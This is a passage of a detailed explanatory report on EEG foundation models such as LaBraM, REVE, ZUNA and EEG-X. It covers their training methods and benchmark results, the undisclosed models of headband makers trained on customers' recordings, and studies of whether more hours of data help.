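Here vᵢ is the correct code for hidden patch i, and p(vᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to that code based on the visible patches. A model that assigned equal probability to all 8,192 codes would have a loss of 9.0 per patch. If it assigned the correct code a probability of 10%, the loss would fall to 2.3. The software then swaps the hidden and visible halves and repeats the prediction, so the model predicts every patch once.

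The codes helped on one test and slightly hurt on another. Jiang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class so that common classes don't dominate. LaBraM scored 64% at sorting clinical EEG into six types of event, while a version that predicted the signal or its spectrum directly scored 56%. The direct version scored about one point higher at separating normal from abnormal recordings. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abnormal recordings are easy to tell apart by eye, so a model can identify them without the higher-level patterns that the codes capture.

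LaBraM is now used mainly as a benchmark for newer models. Its developers pretrained it on about 2,500 hours of EEG in three sizes, with up to 369 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but released only the smallest, with 5.8 million, according to *MAGE* (2026). Outside comparisons therefore usually test the weakest version. A successor, LaBraM++, significantly outperformed the original in *Advancing Brainwave Modeling with a Codebook-Based Foundation Model* (2025).

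### REVE and electrode layouts

REVE can take any arrangement of electrodes, so its training data includes recordings that earlier models could not use. The data comprises 61,415 hours from 24,274 people in 92 datasets, with 396 different electrode names. During pretraining, the software shifts each electrode's coordinates slightly at random, because head size and cap placement vary.

The training data is less varied than the number of datasets suggests, because eight clinical datasets supply 82% of the hours. Most public EEG data also comes from North America and Europe, according to El Ouahidi and colleagues. The standard REVE model, which has 69 million parameters, averaged 71.5% balanced accuracy across nine tasks. The best earlier model, CBraMod from Zhejiang University, averaged 69.0%.

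REVE also reconstructs raw voltages, which Jiang and colleagues had tried and failed to do. Their failure was therefore probably due more to their particular setup than to EEG itself.

*EEGDash Corpus* (2026) retrained the EEG foundation model REVE with its released code and found that each of 16 processors shuffled the data independently. Some batches of recordings went to several processors and others to none, so a pass meant to cover every recording covered only about 64% of them. REVE's training makes many passes, so the model probably saw nearly all the recordings eventually, though some more often than others.

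### ZUNA and invented signals

Most pretrained encoders are useful only after someone adds a classifier, but the main output of Zyphra's ZUNA is the reconstructed signal. The model can estimate what a bad electrode would have recorded, or the signal at a location where there was no electrode.

Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026), in *ZUNA*, built it as a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. During training, the software adds random noise to a clean recording, anywhere from a trace to so much that nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to estimate the noise. In the standard form of the method, the loss is:

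L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₛ, s)‖²

ε is the noise the software added, xₛ is the recording after adding that noise at level s, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. The double bars with the 2 mean adding up the squared differences over all samples. ZUNA uses a closely related method called rectified flow, which is more stable to train.

To fill in a missing channel, ZUNA starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps (50 in ZUNA1.1), guided by an encoder's summary of the existing channels. Each token covers an eighth of a second, and ZUNA places it by three-dimensional position and time, much as REVE does. The first version handled only five-second windows and whole missing channels. ZUNA1.1 accepts windows of half a second to 30 seconds and can also fill gaps in time, such as those left by lost Bluetooth packets.

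Zyphra tested both versions by deleting channels at random and comparing the reconstructions with what the electrodes had recorded. The table shows the error when only a tenth of the channels remained. An error of 0 is perfect, and reconstructing every channel as a flat line would give an error of about 1.

| Dataset | Channels left (about) | ZUNA1.1 | ZUNA | Standard interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
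| Overnight sleep study (awake part for ZUNA) | 8 of 83 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.44 |
| Imagined movement, Berlin | 3 of 32 | 1.49 | 1.14 | 2.72 |
| Real and imagined movement | 6 of 64 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.72 |
| Listening to competing speakers | 26 of 255 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.61 |

Both ZUNA models clearly beat standard interpolation, which estimates a missing channel using only its distance to the others. But in the Berlin recordings, with about as many channels left as a Muse has, both were less accurate than a flat line would have been. Warner and colleagues suspect that the way those recordings had already been cut up hurt the results, so the test may understate the models' accuracy. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a full scalp map made from headband data. Zyphra dropped that exercise for the last part of ZUNA1.1's training, once the model had stopped improving at it.

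Warner and colleagues warn that the model can "hallucinate incorrect EEG signals", because it learns to produce a plausible signal even when the recording contains too little information to determine the real one. They advise treating filled-in channels as estimates, especially in medical decisions. Zyphra repeats the warning on its download page, which also advertises the model for four-channel Muse headbands. If an app used it to fill a gap in a night's recording, a sleep-scoring model could count an invented spindle as evidence of N2 sleep. The app could reduce this risk by running the reconstruction several times from different starting noise and ignoring features that don't appear consistently, though this wouldn't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

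### Predicting representations

Better reconstructions do not necessarily make an encoder more useful. While developing ZUNA1.1, Zyphra found that reconstruction quality and usefulness became less closely related, and it now thinks that predicting the signal may be the wrong way to train classifiers. A model that reconstructs voltages has to learn about everything in them, including jaw tension and mains hum.

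One alternative is to predict the encoder's own description of the hidden part. This approach, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses two copies of the encoder. One processes only the visible patches. The other, the target encoder, processes the whole recording and produces a list of numbers for each patch. A small extra network then has to predict the target encoder's lists for the hidden patches. A typical loss is:

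L = (1/N) × Σᵢ ‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖²

N is again the number of hidden patches, zᵢ is the target encoder's list for hidden patch i, and ẑᵢ is the predicted list. If a patch contains a sleep spindle, its list could record that a spindle occurred but not the exact height of every wave. The model could then predict the list even though it couldn't predict the waveform.

If both encoders gave every patch the same list of numbers, the loss would be zero even though the model had learned nothing. Developers usually prevent this by training only the first encoder directly and setting the target encoder's weights to a slowly updated average of the first encoder's weights.

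EEG2Rep, the 2024 system that Emotiv tested on distracted drivers, already worked broadly like this. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) pretrained REVE's smallest encoder, which has 12 million parameters, both by JEPA and by reconstructing the signal. The encoder and the training task are separate choices, so a company could keep its encoder and change how it trains it.

### Matching two versions of a recording

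Contrastive learning avoids filling anything in. The software makes two altered versions of the same stretch of EEG, and the model has to recognise that they belong together. CoCoT-EEG, which Mahuas, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) presented in *CoCoT-EEG*, alters its recordings in ways that imitate real faults. It may silence a channel, add noise, blank out a stretch of time or remove a band of frequencies. The encoder turns each version into a list of numbers, and training minimises:

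L = −ln [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ⁻/τ) ) ]

Here q is the list for one version of a recording, k⁺ is the list for the other version, and the kⱼ⁻ are lists from other recordings. CoCoT-EEG compares q against 65,536 of these other lists at a time. The dot is a similarity score from −1 to 1. The temperature τ, set at 0.07, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity, and exp is the exponential function.

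Suppose every other recording has a similarity of 0 to q. If the matching version scores 0.5, the fraction in the square brackets is only 2% and the loss is 4.0, because the 65,536 other recordings together add far more to the denominator than the match does. If it scores 0.9, the fraction rises to 85% and the loss drops to 0.16. To produce a score that high, the encoder has to ignore whatever the alterations changed and keep what makes the recording distinctive.

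Mahuas and colleagues, most of whom work for the Paris company Sigma Nova, pretrained the same network with a contrastive method and with reconstruction. The contrastive version did better on most tasks, by 7.9 percentage points on recognising nine emotions and 2.9 on imagined movements. The reconstruction version did better at detecting seizures, by 2.7 points. They point out that a seizure is a very large signal, which favours a model that concentrates on large signals. They used CBraMod's training recipe for the reconstruction version. It may not have suited their network, so more tuning could reduce the contrastive version's lead.

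### Fine-tuning and linear probing

After pretraining, the encoder outputs lists of numbers that a customer can't interpret. To turn them into sleep stages, a developer needs overnight recordings labelled with those stages. The method that takes the least computation is linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. For example, each of REVE's tokens is a list of 512 numbers. The developer could average all the tokens in a 30-second window and calculate a weighted sum of the result for each of the five sleep stages. This classifier would have 2,565 adjustable numbers, and 200 labelled nights would provide more than 180,000 windows to train it.

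Fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder. El Ouahidi and colleagues first train the classifier alone, so that its early mistakes don't damage the encoder, and then train both. To limit the changes to the encoder, they use LoRA, which leaves a table of weights as it is and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables together. A 512 × 512 table has 262,144 numbers, but if the thinner tables were 512 × 8 and 8 × 512, training would set only 8,192.

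The table shows balanced accuracy at classifying four kinds of imagined movement, where guessing would score 25%. The models had not trained on recordings from the people in the test.

| Model | Encoder unchanged | Fine-tuned | Same network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM (smallest) | 37% | 62% | – |
| CBraMod | 38% | 64% | 62% |
| REVE (standard) | 54% | 65% | 54% |

Pretraining raised REVE's final score by 11 points but CBraMod's by only two, so CBraMod's network learned nearly as much from the labelled examples alone. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that pretraining taught a model much. A company that advertises such a score should also report how the same network performs without pretraining.

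Linear probing tests the pretraining more directly, but its results depend on how the classifier reads the encoder's output. When El Ouahidi and colleagues reran CBraMod with an unchanged encoder and a classifier that received every token separately, it scored 53%, slightly above REVE's 51% under the same conditions. When they combined the tokens into a summary first, CBraMod's score fell to 26%, barely better than guessing. The wide gap in the table's first column is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between the two encoders than it appears.

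Fine-tuning the whole model usually works best. It performed best in seven of the eight studies in Portmann and Morishima's review that compared it with other methods. Liu and colleagues tested 12 public models on 13 datasets and found that linear probing was often not enough, and that specialised models trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks. Linear probing still has a practical advantage for a headband maker, because one unchanged encoder could run on the phone and serve several small classifiers, whereas full fine-tuning would require a separate encoder for each task.

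### What changes with four channels

At one token per channel per second, an eight-hour night on a four-channel headband gives:

4 channels × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 115,200 tokens

A half-hour hospital recording with 20 channels gives 36,000 tokens. A consumer headband produces very few tokens per second but records for much longer.

Comparing every token in an eight-hour, four-channel recording with every other token would take about 13 billion comparisons in each layer. LaBraM limits its input to 256 tokens, which would be 64 seconds of the recording. Splitting the night into 450 windows of that length reduces the work to about 29 million comparisons per layer, but the model then can't use anything more than about a minute away, while a sleep cycle lasts about an hour and a half.

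Developers could avoid this by summarising each window and giving the summaries to a second network, as Bitbrain's sleep scorer does. They could also use a state-space model, a type of network whose workload grows only in proportion to the length of the recording. *LUNA* describes a model that instead reduces the workload by compressing all the channels into a summary of fixed size. This helps with a 128-channel cap but would make little difference with a headband.

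Having few electrodes also makes the pretraining tasks less effective. REVE hides groups of electrodes that lie within 3 centimetres of each other, but no two of the Muse's sensors are that close, so each group would contain a single channel. The model could often fill in a hidden forehead channel from the one on the other side, especially during a blink, which both sensors pick up strongly. Because the channels share a reference, the model could also get a low loss by copying the noise from a loose reference contact from one channel to another. If all four channels were hidden at once for a few seconds, the model would have to use how the signal changes over time.

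Electrode coordinates are almost useless if every recording comes from the same headband, because they never vary. They would matter if a company combined its headband recordings with hospital recordings.

Contrastive learning has a different problem with sleep, because many of the recordings it contrasts can come from the same sleep stage. About 41% of an average night is N2, so if CoCoT-EEG's 65,536 comparison recordings came from random moments of sleep, nearly 27,000 would be N2. For each stretch of N2, training would push the model to treat those recordings as different from it, although sleep scoring requires treating them as alike. A company with many nights from each customer could also treat two nights from one person as a match, which would teach the encoder what is stable about that person and might help with estimating age. But the encoder would then tend to ignore differences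 between good and bad nights, and it would also get better at recognising individuals.

The closest public test of a four-channel model uses sleep recordings from a Dutch hospital. CoCoT-EEG reached a balanced accuracy of 73.7% on them without pretraining, and pretraining on about 27,000 hours of hospital EEG raised this modestly to 76.1%. REVE's encoder, left unchanged, reached 65% in its standard size and 71% in its largest. Four channels are evidently enough for such a model to work, but hospital staff attached the electrodes, so the recordings were probably much cleaner than a headband's.

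### How far the comparison with language models goes

Companies often compare brain foundation models with the models behind chatbots, and the training methods have a lot in common. Both split their data into tokens, use transformers and learn without labels by predicting missing pieces. Training language models to guess hidden words was standard practice before EEG researchers adopted the idea.

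Chatbots learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it, but only two of the 19 EEG models that Portmann and Morishima reviewed relied on this method alone. A language model can answer a question by continuing the text, so its training is already close to how it is used. A model that predicts the next second of EEG produces more EEG, and it needs labelled examples before it can classify the person as asleep or awake. Liu and colleagues note that current EEG models are mostly used for classification, while general foundation models handle very different kinds of task. Zyphra hopes eventually to connect an EEG encoder to a language model, but it says it first needs an encoder with more useful representations.

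EEG tokens also differ from words, which people choose to convey something and dictionaries define. A one-second patch of EEG starts and stops at an arbitrary point, may contain mostly muscle activity, and has no agreed meaning. LaBraM's codes look more like a vocabulary, but each code represents patches with similar spectra, and nobody has defined what it indicates about the brain.

This makes token counts a poor basis for comparison. At one token per channel per second, Interaxon's archive of 16.7 million hours would come to about 240 billion tokens, not far short of the 300 billion used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. But the 14,400 tokens a headband produces during an hour of deep sleep are nearly all variations on the same slow waves, so they contain far less variety than an hour's worth of reading.

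## The foundation models of Interaxon, Emotiv and other device makers

Interaxon calls its model the Foundational Brain Model. Emotiv calls its model Axon and also describes it as a Large Brain Model. According to press accounts of the *Science* investigation, both companies trained their models on customers' recordings. The companies themselves give very little technical detail when describing the two models. Emotiv's researchers have described another model, EEG-X, much more fully, but they trained it on public data.

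In the table, "published" means a research paper gives the details, "asserted" means the company makes the claim without giving evidence, and "reported" means the information comes from journalists.

| | Foundational Brain Model (Interaxon) | Axon (Emotiv) | EEG-X (Emotiv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 50,000 hours from customers (reported); over 1 billion minutes (asserted) | Recordings from users of higher-end devices (reported); amount unknown | Public research and hospital recordings (published) |
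| Architecture | Transformer (asserted); size unknown | Unknown | Four-layer transformer (published) |
| Training task | Participant-level contrastive learning (asserted, though perhaps for a different model) | Unknown | Predicting hidden parts of the recording (published) |
| Uses | Sleep staging, grouping people, flagging anomalies (asserted) | Modelling brain states and cognitive performance (asserted) | Seven classification tasks (published) |
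| Test results | Sleep staging as good as experts' (asserted, no figures) | Unknown | Published |
| Availability | Part of Interaxon's platform (asserted) | Part of Emotiv's platform (asserted) | Models and code online (published) |

### Interaxon's Foundational Brain Model

In its June 2025 announcement, Muse describes the model as a transformer, like the networks behind ChatGPT. It doesn't give the number of parameters, the length of recording the model can process or the training task. Knowing that the model is a transformer doesn't tell us much about it, since LaBraM, REVE and ZUNA are all transformers and work quite differently.

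Interaxon says developers can fine-tune the model for new uses, such as detecting cognitive decline, "without costly new datasets". Bitbrain's sleep-staging results show that pretraining can reduce the number of labelled examples a developer needs. But a detector of cognitive decline would still need recordings from people whose decline a doctor had confirmed, and those recordings are the expensive part of such a dataset.

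The announcement also describes the training data as multimodal, meaning it includes signals besides EEG. Interaxon's newest headband, the Muse S Athena, measures blood oxygen and uses near-infrared light to track blood flow in the cortex, a technique called fNIRS. But the Athena had only recently gone on sale, and Interaxon had already announced a trained model in March 2025, so that model's training data can hardly have included many fNIRS recordings from customers.

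The amount of EEG used for training is also uncertain. The announcement's subtitle says that Interaxon trained the model on "the world's largest EEG dataset", but Bradbury and other journalists give a figure of about 50,000 hours, a tiny part of the archive. The body of the announcement says only that the archive of over 1 billion minutes "underpins" the model. That could be true if Interaxon drew its training set from the archive, but most readers would assume that Interaxon had used all of it.

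Using a sample would be reasonable, because much of the archive is probably noisy or repetitive. Interaxon could end the uncertainty by publishing how many hours of recordings, from how many people, it used to train each version.

### Participant-level contrastive learning

The best clue to Interaxon's training method is the abstract of a talk at Microsoft by Abou Jaoude and colleagues, all from the company. They describe combining transformers with "participant-level contrastive learning". They don't name the Foundational Brain Model, but they are probably describing the same line of work. They promise "notable advancements" but give no figures.

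The contrastive method in CoCoT-EEG matches two altered copies of the same stretch of EEG. The participant-level method matches two different stretches from the same person. In a typical version, the software picks 256 people at random and takes two windows from each. The encoder turns every window into a list of numbers. Training then pulls the two lists from each person together and pushes lists from different people apart, by minimising:

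L = −ln [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ′/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the list for person i's first window and zᵢ′ is the list for their second. The sum runs over the second windows of all 256 people, including person i. As in CoCoT-EEG, the dot is a similarity score and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to it. The fraction in the brackets is the probability the model assigns to the correct match. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 windows would have a loss of 5.5, and one that assigned 50% to the correct match would have a loss of 0.69.

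If one of a customer's windows comes from N2 sleep and the other from REM, the sleep stage doesn't help the encoder match them, because about 40 of the other people's second windows will also be from REM. The encoder does better by using a feature that both windows share, such as overall signal strength, which depends partly on skull thickness. Over millions of these comparisons, it learns to keep the features that stay constant for a person and discard those that change, such as sleep stage.

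This method should make the model good at estimating age and perhaps at detecting long-term illness. Headband recordings contain the necessary information. In the Muse age study, roughly four-fifths of the variation in people's estimated brain age during sleep was stable from night to night. The method is less suited to sleep staging or focus scores, which depend on changes within one person.

Developers can limit that weakness by taking both windows from the same ten minutes. The two will then usually share a sleep stage, so training encourages the encoder to preserve information about it. They will also share any loose electrode, and training will encourage the encoder to preserve its effects too. Fine-tuning on overnight recordings labelled by sleep stage can also restore much of the information about those stages. Interaxon may combine several training tasks, which would reduce these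 problems.

The encoder could also find the match by recognising the headband, since most customers presumably wear the same one every night and the hardware leaves spurious peaks in some recordings. Mains hum could also distinguish customers in Europe from those in North America. Filtering removes the known problems, but a developer would still need to check that the encoder recognises people after they switch headbands.

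The best evidence for matching by person comes from heart signals. In *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), Apple researchers compared it with matching two altered copies of one segment, using electrical recordings of the heart and optical recordings of the pulse. Matching by person gave significantly better predictions for both. The main comparison made one prediction per participant, which favours a method that learns what is constant about someone, but the researchers saw similar gains when predicting from single segments. EEG changes far more between waking and deep sleep than a pulse does, so the advantage may not carry over to EEG.

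The number of people matters a lot for this kind of training because the encoder learns by telling them apart. If Interaxon trained on the 80,000 sessions it announced in March 2025 and required at least two sessions per person, the model learned from at most 40,000 people. The number could be much lower if frequent users supplied most of the sessions.

A model trained this way would also be good at recognising individuals. Other researchers have built an EEG foundation model, *NeuroShield* (2026), for that purpose.

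### Grouping people and flagging anomalies

Interaxon says its model can cluster people by neural patterns that "may reflect cognitive resilience or early decline". Participant-level training suits the clustering part of this claim because it should place each customer's sessions close together. The software could then average those sessions into a single point and group customers whose points are near each other.

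It is hard to tell what the people in each cluster have in common. Their brains might be ageing quickly, or they might just be older, have thick hair or take the same antidepressant. To find out, Interaxon would need to give customers cognitive tests over several years and check whether their cluster predicted decline better than their age did. The announcement cites no such study.

It also says that the model can detect "subtle anomalies in recovery" that may be early signs of neurological problems. An app could do this by measuring how far each night lies from the customer's usual position. But participant-level training makes this harder, because it rewards the encoder for placing a person's unusual nights close to their ordinary ones.

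False alarms would be common as well. If the app flagged the most unusual 1% of nights, a healthy customer who wore the band every night would get three or four warnings a year. Jet lag, alcohol or a badly fitted band could cause most of them.

Finally, Interaxon says that "translation layers" connect the model to generative AI. These are probably a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form a language model can process. A chatbot could then discuss a customer's overnight recording in plain language. It could easily sound convincing, so the important test would be whether its statements about the recording were correct. The announcement gives no results for such a test either.

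### Emotiv's Axon

Emotiv describes Axon as a "universal EEG foundation model / Large Brain Model" and presents it as part of its infrastructure for "cognitive AI". The company says its platform spans more than 140 countries and 4,000 institutions, but it does not say how many of the platform's users contributed recordings to Axon. On the same page, Emotiv gives no architecture, training task or test result for the model.

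The name "Large Brain Model" can cause confusion because the paper that introduced LaBraM also uses it. Axon and LaBraM are unrelated as far as anyone has disclosed. University researchers built LaBraM, and Emotiv's researchers treat it as a competitor in their tests. LaBraM's published scores therefore don't show how well Axon works.

Emotiv gave more detail about its early work in January 2025, before any of these accounts used the name Axon. Le wrote that the company had spent the previous year removing noise, combining different datasets and spreading the training across several machines, which cut training time by 25%. It had improved EEG2Rep, the system it had tested on distracted drivers, and had begun testing a state-space model called Mamba. Le reported that Mamba was more accurate than EEG2Rep, used less memory and trained faster, which would help Emotiv run it on a phone or headset.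 Training one model on several tasks at once had also improved its results on epilepsy and attention. Le gave no accuracy figures for these results.

Hanley and colleagues write that Emotiv has trained a foundation model on a public archive from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia and its own proprietary data. They cite a 2025 paper on EEGM2, a model that uses the second version of Mamba, which fits Le's account. "Proprietary data" could mean recordings from customers or from volunteers in Emotiv's own experiments. The distinction matters because a volunteer agrees to take part in a particular study, whereas a customer may only have accepted a licence agreement. Le says that users created Emotiv's dataset by sharing their recordings and that the company is building its foundation model on that dataset, which suggests that customers' EEG was included. Press coverage of the *Science*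 investigation reports more directly that Emotiv trained its Large Brain Model on recordings from users of its higher-end devices.

### EEG-X

The best-documented model from a headset maker is EEG-X, which Foumani, Ghane and colleagues (2025) designed to work with any headset and cope with noise. Four of the paper's six authors work for Emotiv, including its co-founder Geoff Mackellar, and the other two are at Monash University.

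Emotiv's headsets, which include earpieces, have very different electrode layouts, so the company can pool its recordings only if a model accepts every layout. Like REVE, EEG-X identifies each electrode by its coordinates on the head. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with a learned entry for each electrode, average accuracy on unfamiliar headsets fell by 8.5 percentage points.

The model trains on two tasks at once. In the first, it predicts an encoder's description of hidden patches, much as EEG2Rep does. In the second, it reconstructs a clean version of the recording from the noisy one. Software makes the clean version by splitting the recording into separate sources, labeling each as brain, eye, muscle, heart or electrical noise, and recombining only the useful ones.

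Foumani and colleagues also measured the model's reconstruction errors differently. To show why, they use an artificial signal with a large wave at 2 Hz, a smaller one at 20 Hz and a very small one at 100 Hz. A reconstruction that kept the slow wave but lost all of the 20 Hz wave had a squared error of only 0.58, while one that kept most of the faster activity but weakened the slow wave had an error of 6.14. A model trained on squared error would therefore learn to reconstruct slow waves well but reconstruct the beta band poorly, even though that band matters for estimating alertness.

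To solve this, they pass both signals through a set of random filters before comparing them. The reconstruction that had lost the 20 Hz wave now scored worse, with an error of 9.26 against 6.74 for the other.

To test EEG-X on unfamiliar headsets, the researchers pretrained it on about 1,140 hours of 19-channel recordings from Temple. They then left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier for each new task. The table shows balanced accuracy.

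| Task | Channels | People in dataset | Guessing | Best rival | EEG-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes open or closed | 14 | 13 | 50% | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Four imagined movements | 22 | 9 | 25% | 32.4% | 37.6% |
| Which of three flickering lights someone is watching, if any | 8 | 12 | 25% | 42.1% | 57.2% |

These are large improvements, but the researchers held back only two or three people in each dataset, a fifth of the total, for testing. One person with unusually clear alpha waves could change the first result considerably. The paper gives margins of about 1.3 points from five runs but doesn't specify whether each run used different people.

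EEG-X's lead was much smaller when the researchers pretrained and tested each model on the same dataset. EEG-X beat the best rival by 2.7 points at detecting mental workload and by 0.4 at identifying abnormal hospital recordings. It reached only 58% at telling high from low emotional arousal, so a better foundation model helped little with one of the hardest tasks for which headset makers sell scores.

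The workload results also depend heavily on the test. EEG2Rep had an AUROC of 74% on the workload dataset in the 2024 paper and 86% in the EEG-X paper. That difference is far larger than EEG-X's lead over EEG2Rep, so a company could make a model look better by choosing a favourable test.

When Foumani and colleagues removed noise from the recordings before giving them to the model, its accuracy on mental workload fell from 75.1% to 70.7%. They conclude that cleaning also removes some brain activity, which is plausible. Some of the "noise" may instead have helped the model, because people doing a demanding task on a screen move their eyes and tense their muscles differently from people at rest. A workload score that relied on eye movements might still be useful, but it wouldn't measure what customers think it does.

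Interaxon could not easily copy the cleaning method. The standard technique, independent component analysis, can separate a recording into no more sources than it has channels. Emotiv's researchers used 13 sources for its 14-channel headsets. Interaxon's Muse headband would allow only four, so brain activity, blinks and jaw tension would often be mixed in the same source.

The EEG-X paper doesn't mention Axon. Emotiv may have retrained EEG-X on customers' recordings and renamed it Axon, since "universal" would fairly describe a model that accepts any headset. It may equally have built Axon on Mamba. If Emotiv published Axon's results on the same seven datasets, outsiders could at least see whether the customers' recordings had helped.

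### Models from other companies

Neurosity, another neurotechnology start-up, has released an open-source brain foundation model, according to Hanley and colleagues. They write that Neurosity used the Temple recordings and "likely" added data from its own device. The use of device data is their inference, so Neurosity can't be counted among the companies known to have trained on customers' data.

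Neurable says its training data is de-identified and was collected with consent, which could describe data from either paid volunteers or customers. In April 2026, the company announced that it was moving to licensing its technology for other manufacturers to build into their own products (Neurable, 2026). If recordings from those products are sent back to Neurable, a wearer's consent could depend on both companies' terms.

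BioSerenity, a medical EEG company, has published more than most headband makers. In *Leveraging EEG Foundation Models for Data-efficient and Clinically Robust Neurological Diagnostics*, Gimenez, Bettinardi and colleagues report that the company's model separated normal from abnormal recordings with an AUROC of 97% on the company's own data and 91% on a public dataset. The public recordings may be harder to classify or less reliably labelled, but the gap is still a good reason to want outside tests of models that companies have checked only on their own customers' data.

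Apple has patented an EEG sensor for earphones, but its published foundation models use other signals. *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes training on pulse and motion recordings from about 172,000 Apple Watch owners. They had all joined the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which Apple runs with the American Heart Association and a Boston hospital, and given informed consent through a research app. A company can therefore build a very large training set from its customers' data by asking for their consent first.

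The Apple researchers also limited the influence of frequent users. They drew about 20 million segments, an average of roughly 116 per person, taking at least four from each person and keeping the numbers as even as possible. If a headband maker sampled its archive at random, the people who wore the band most would dominate the training data.

Their training method might suit headbands too. They trained a "teacher" model on the pulse recordings, then used it to train a second model that needs only motion data. A headband maker could train a teacher on full-cap EEG, then use it to train a headband model on recordings from volunteers who wore both devices at once. The headband model still couldn't recover activity that never reached its four sensors, but it might learn to make better use of the signals they pick up.

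## Whether more hours of recordings make better models

Interaxon and Emotiv both advertise the size of their EEG archives. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams tested whether more recordings make a better model by pretraining the same model on different amounts of EEG. More recordings nearly always helped at first, but the teams disagree about when the improvement stops, with answers ranging from a few hundred hours to more than 30,000. They worked mostly with hospital and laboratory recordings, so their results apply only indirectly to headbands.

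### Ten encoders and three collections

The largest of these tests is *LaBraM at Scale*, which appeared in November 2026. The researchers kept LaBraM's basic design and trained ten encoders of 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters on three collections of EEG. They fine-tuned each encoder on 23 tasks, including sleep staging, emotion recognition and imagined movement, and averaged the balanced accuracy.

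The smallest collection, Quark, has 25,067 hours from nine datasets, and 94% of it comes from Temple University Hospital. Atom has about twice as many hours, from 521 datasets that cover many more tasks and settings. Molecule has 79,910 hours, but about 89% of what it adds to Atom is intensive-care recordings. The researchers also trained some encoders on random parts of Atom and Molecule.

| Training data | Hours | Base encoder (5.8 million parameters) | Large encoder (46 million) |
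|---|---|---|---|
| All of Quark | 25,067 | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| A tenth of Atom | 4,963 | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| A fifth of Atom | 9,926 | 53.4% | 55.3% |
| Half of Atom | 24,814 | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| All of Atom | 49,628 | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| A fifth of Molecule | About 16,000 | 56.4% | – |
| All of Molecule | 79,910 | 55.3% | 56.7% |

Pretraining helped, since the Base encoder scored only 44.7% without it. But more hours did not reliably raise the scores. A tenth of Atom gave better results than all of Quark, though it had only a fifth as many hours. Molecule has 61% more hours than Atom, but using it instead changed the scores by less than one point, and the Large encoder did slightly worse.

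The researchers suggest that Atom's variety explains its advantage over Quark. This is plausible, but they didn't test the effect of variety separately. They also used different training settings for the two collections and built a separate codebook for each, so variety may not be the only cause.

The best score in the study was 59.05%, from a Large encoder trained on Atom. That is 3.6 points above the best earlier model, the largest version of REVE, which has about eight times as many parameters and trained on more hours of recordings. However, the researchers chose the point in training where the encoder scored highest on the same 23 tasks, which inflates its score. By the end of training, its score had dropped to 57.07%, still ahead of REVE's 55.44%.

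To estimate how many hours an encoder can use, the researchers fitted a curve to 12 of their results:

best number of hours ≈ 22,100 × (parameters / 5.8 million)^0.292

By this formula, the peak is at about 22,000 hours for the Base encoder and 40,000 for the Large one, and an encoder needs about eleven times as many parameters to make use of twice as many hours.

Twelve results are very few for fitting such a curve, and the researchers required the Large encoder's peak to fall between 24,814 and 49,628 hours. Every run made 50 passes through its data, so an encoder with more hours trained for longer. Longer training can itself make an encoder worse. The Large encoder on Atom lost its two points over the last 20 passes, even as it kept getting better at predicting hidden patches. So some of the decline that the formula attributes to extra hours may come from overtraining.

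### Pretrained encoders and untrained copies

*Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models*, also from November 2026, measured how much pretraining contributes. A team at Télécom Paris took 23 published encoders, including LaBraM, REVE and ZUNA1.1, and made a copy of each with the same network but random weights. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each version, leaving the encoders unchanged, and compared the results on 34 datasets.

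An untrained encoder still preserves some information about the signal, as random filters do, so comparing it with the pretrained encoder isolates what the latter learned from unlabelled EEG. Pretraining raised Cohen's kappa by 0.162 for sleep staging and by 0.105 for clinical tasks such as detecting abnormal recordings. It added 0.055 for identifying which flickering light someone was watching and 0.029 for imagined movement, but neither gain was clearly different from zero.

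Event-related responses are small voltage changes that follow an event, such as a flash or a sound, by a fixed fraction of a second. For these responses, the change was −0.002. The recordings did contain the information, because a small conventional network trained on the labels reached a kappa of 0.26 on this task, while the pretrained encoders reached 0.02.

Pretraining helped most on sleep, where it raised kappa from 0.27 to 0.43, but even there the conventional network did better, at 0.53. These scores are far below the 0.76 that the Muse S achieved in Ottawa, but the test was much harder because the Paris team used four-second windows instead of 30-second ones and scaled every window to the same overall strength, which hides the height of deep sleep's slow waves.

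The team then also gave both classifiers classical features, including the strength of each frequency and how closely the channels rose and fell together. Banville and colleagues used similar features to predict age from Muse recordings. With these features added, the average advantage of pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002, and for sleep and clinical tasks it fell below 0.01. An engineer could therefore directly calculate most of what the encoders had learned from thousands of hours of EEG, at least in a form that a simple classifier could use.

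A further experiment suggests why. The team scrambled their training recordings by shifting the wave at each frequency by a random amount, the same on every channel, which keeps the strength of each rhythm and the relationships between channels but destroys the shape and timing of individual waves. An encoder pretrained on scrambled EEG did just as well on real EEG as one pretrained on the originals, with an average kappa of 0.349 against 0.347. But when the team trained the small conventional network on scrambled recordings, its score for event-related responses fell from 0.34 to zero. The pretraining exercise evidently doesn't require the timing information that the event-related task depends on, and more hours of the same exercise are unlikely to fix that.

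The team also varied the amount of data directly, pretraining a small version of REVE, with 12.7 million parameters, on between 22 and 23,164 hours of recordings from Temple. Beyond 222 hours, no group of tasks gained more than 0.012 in kappa, or roughly one percentage point of accuracy. The team tested each amount only once, so small differences could be chance, but they would very likely have seen a large benefit from the other 23,000 hours.

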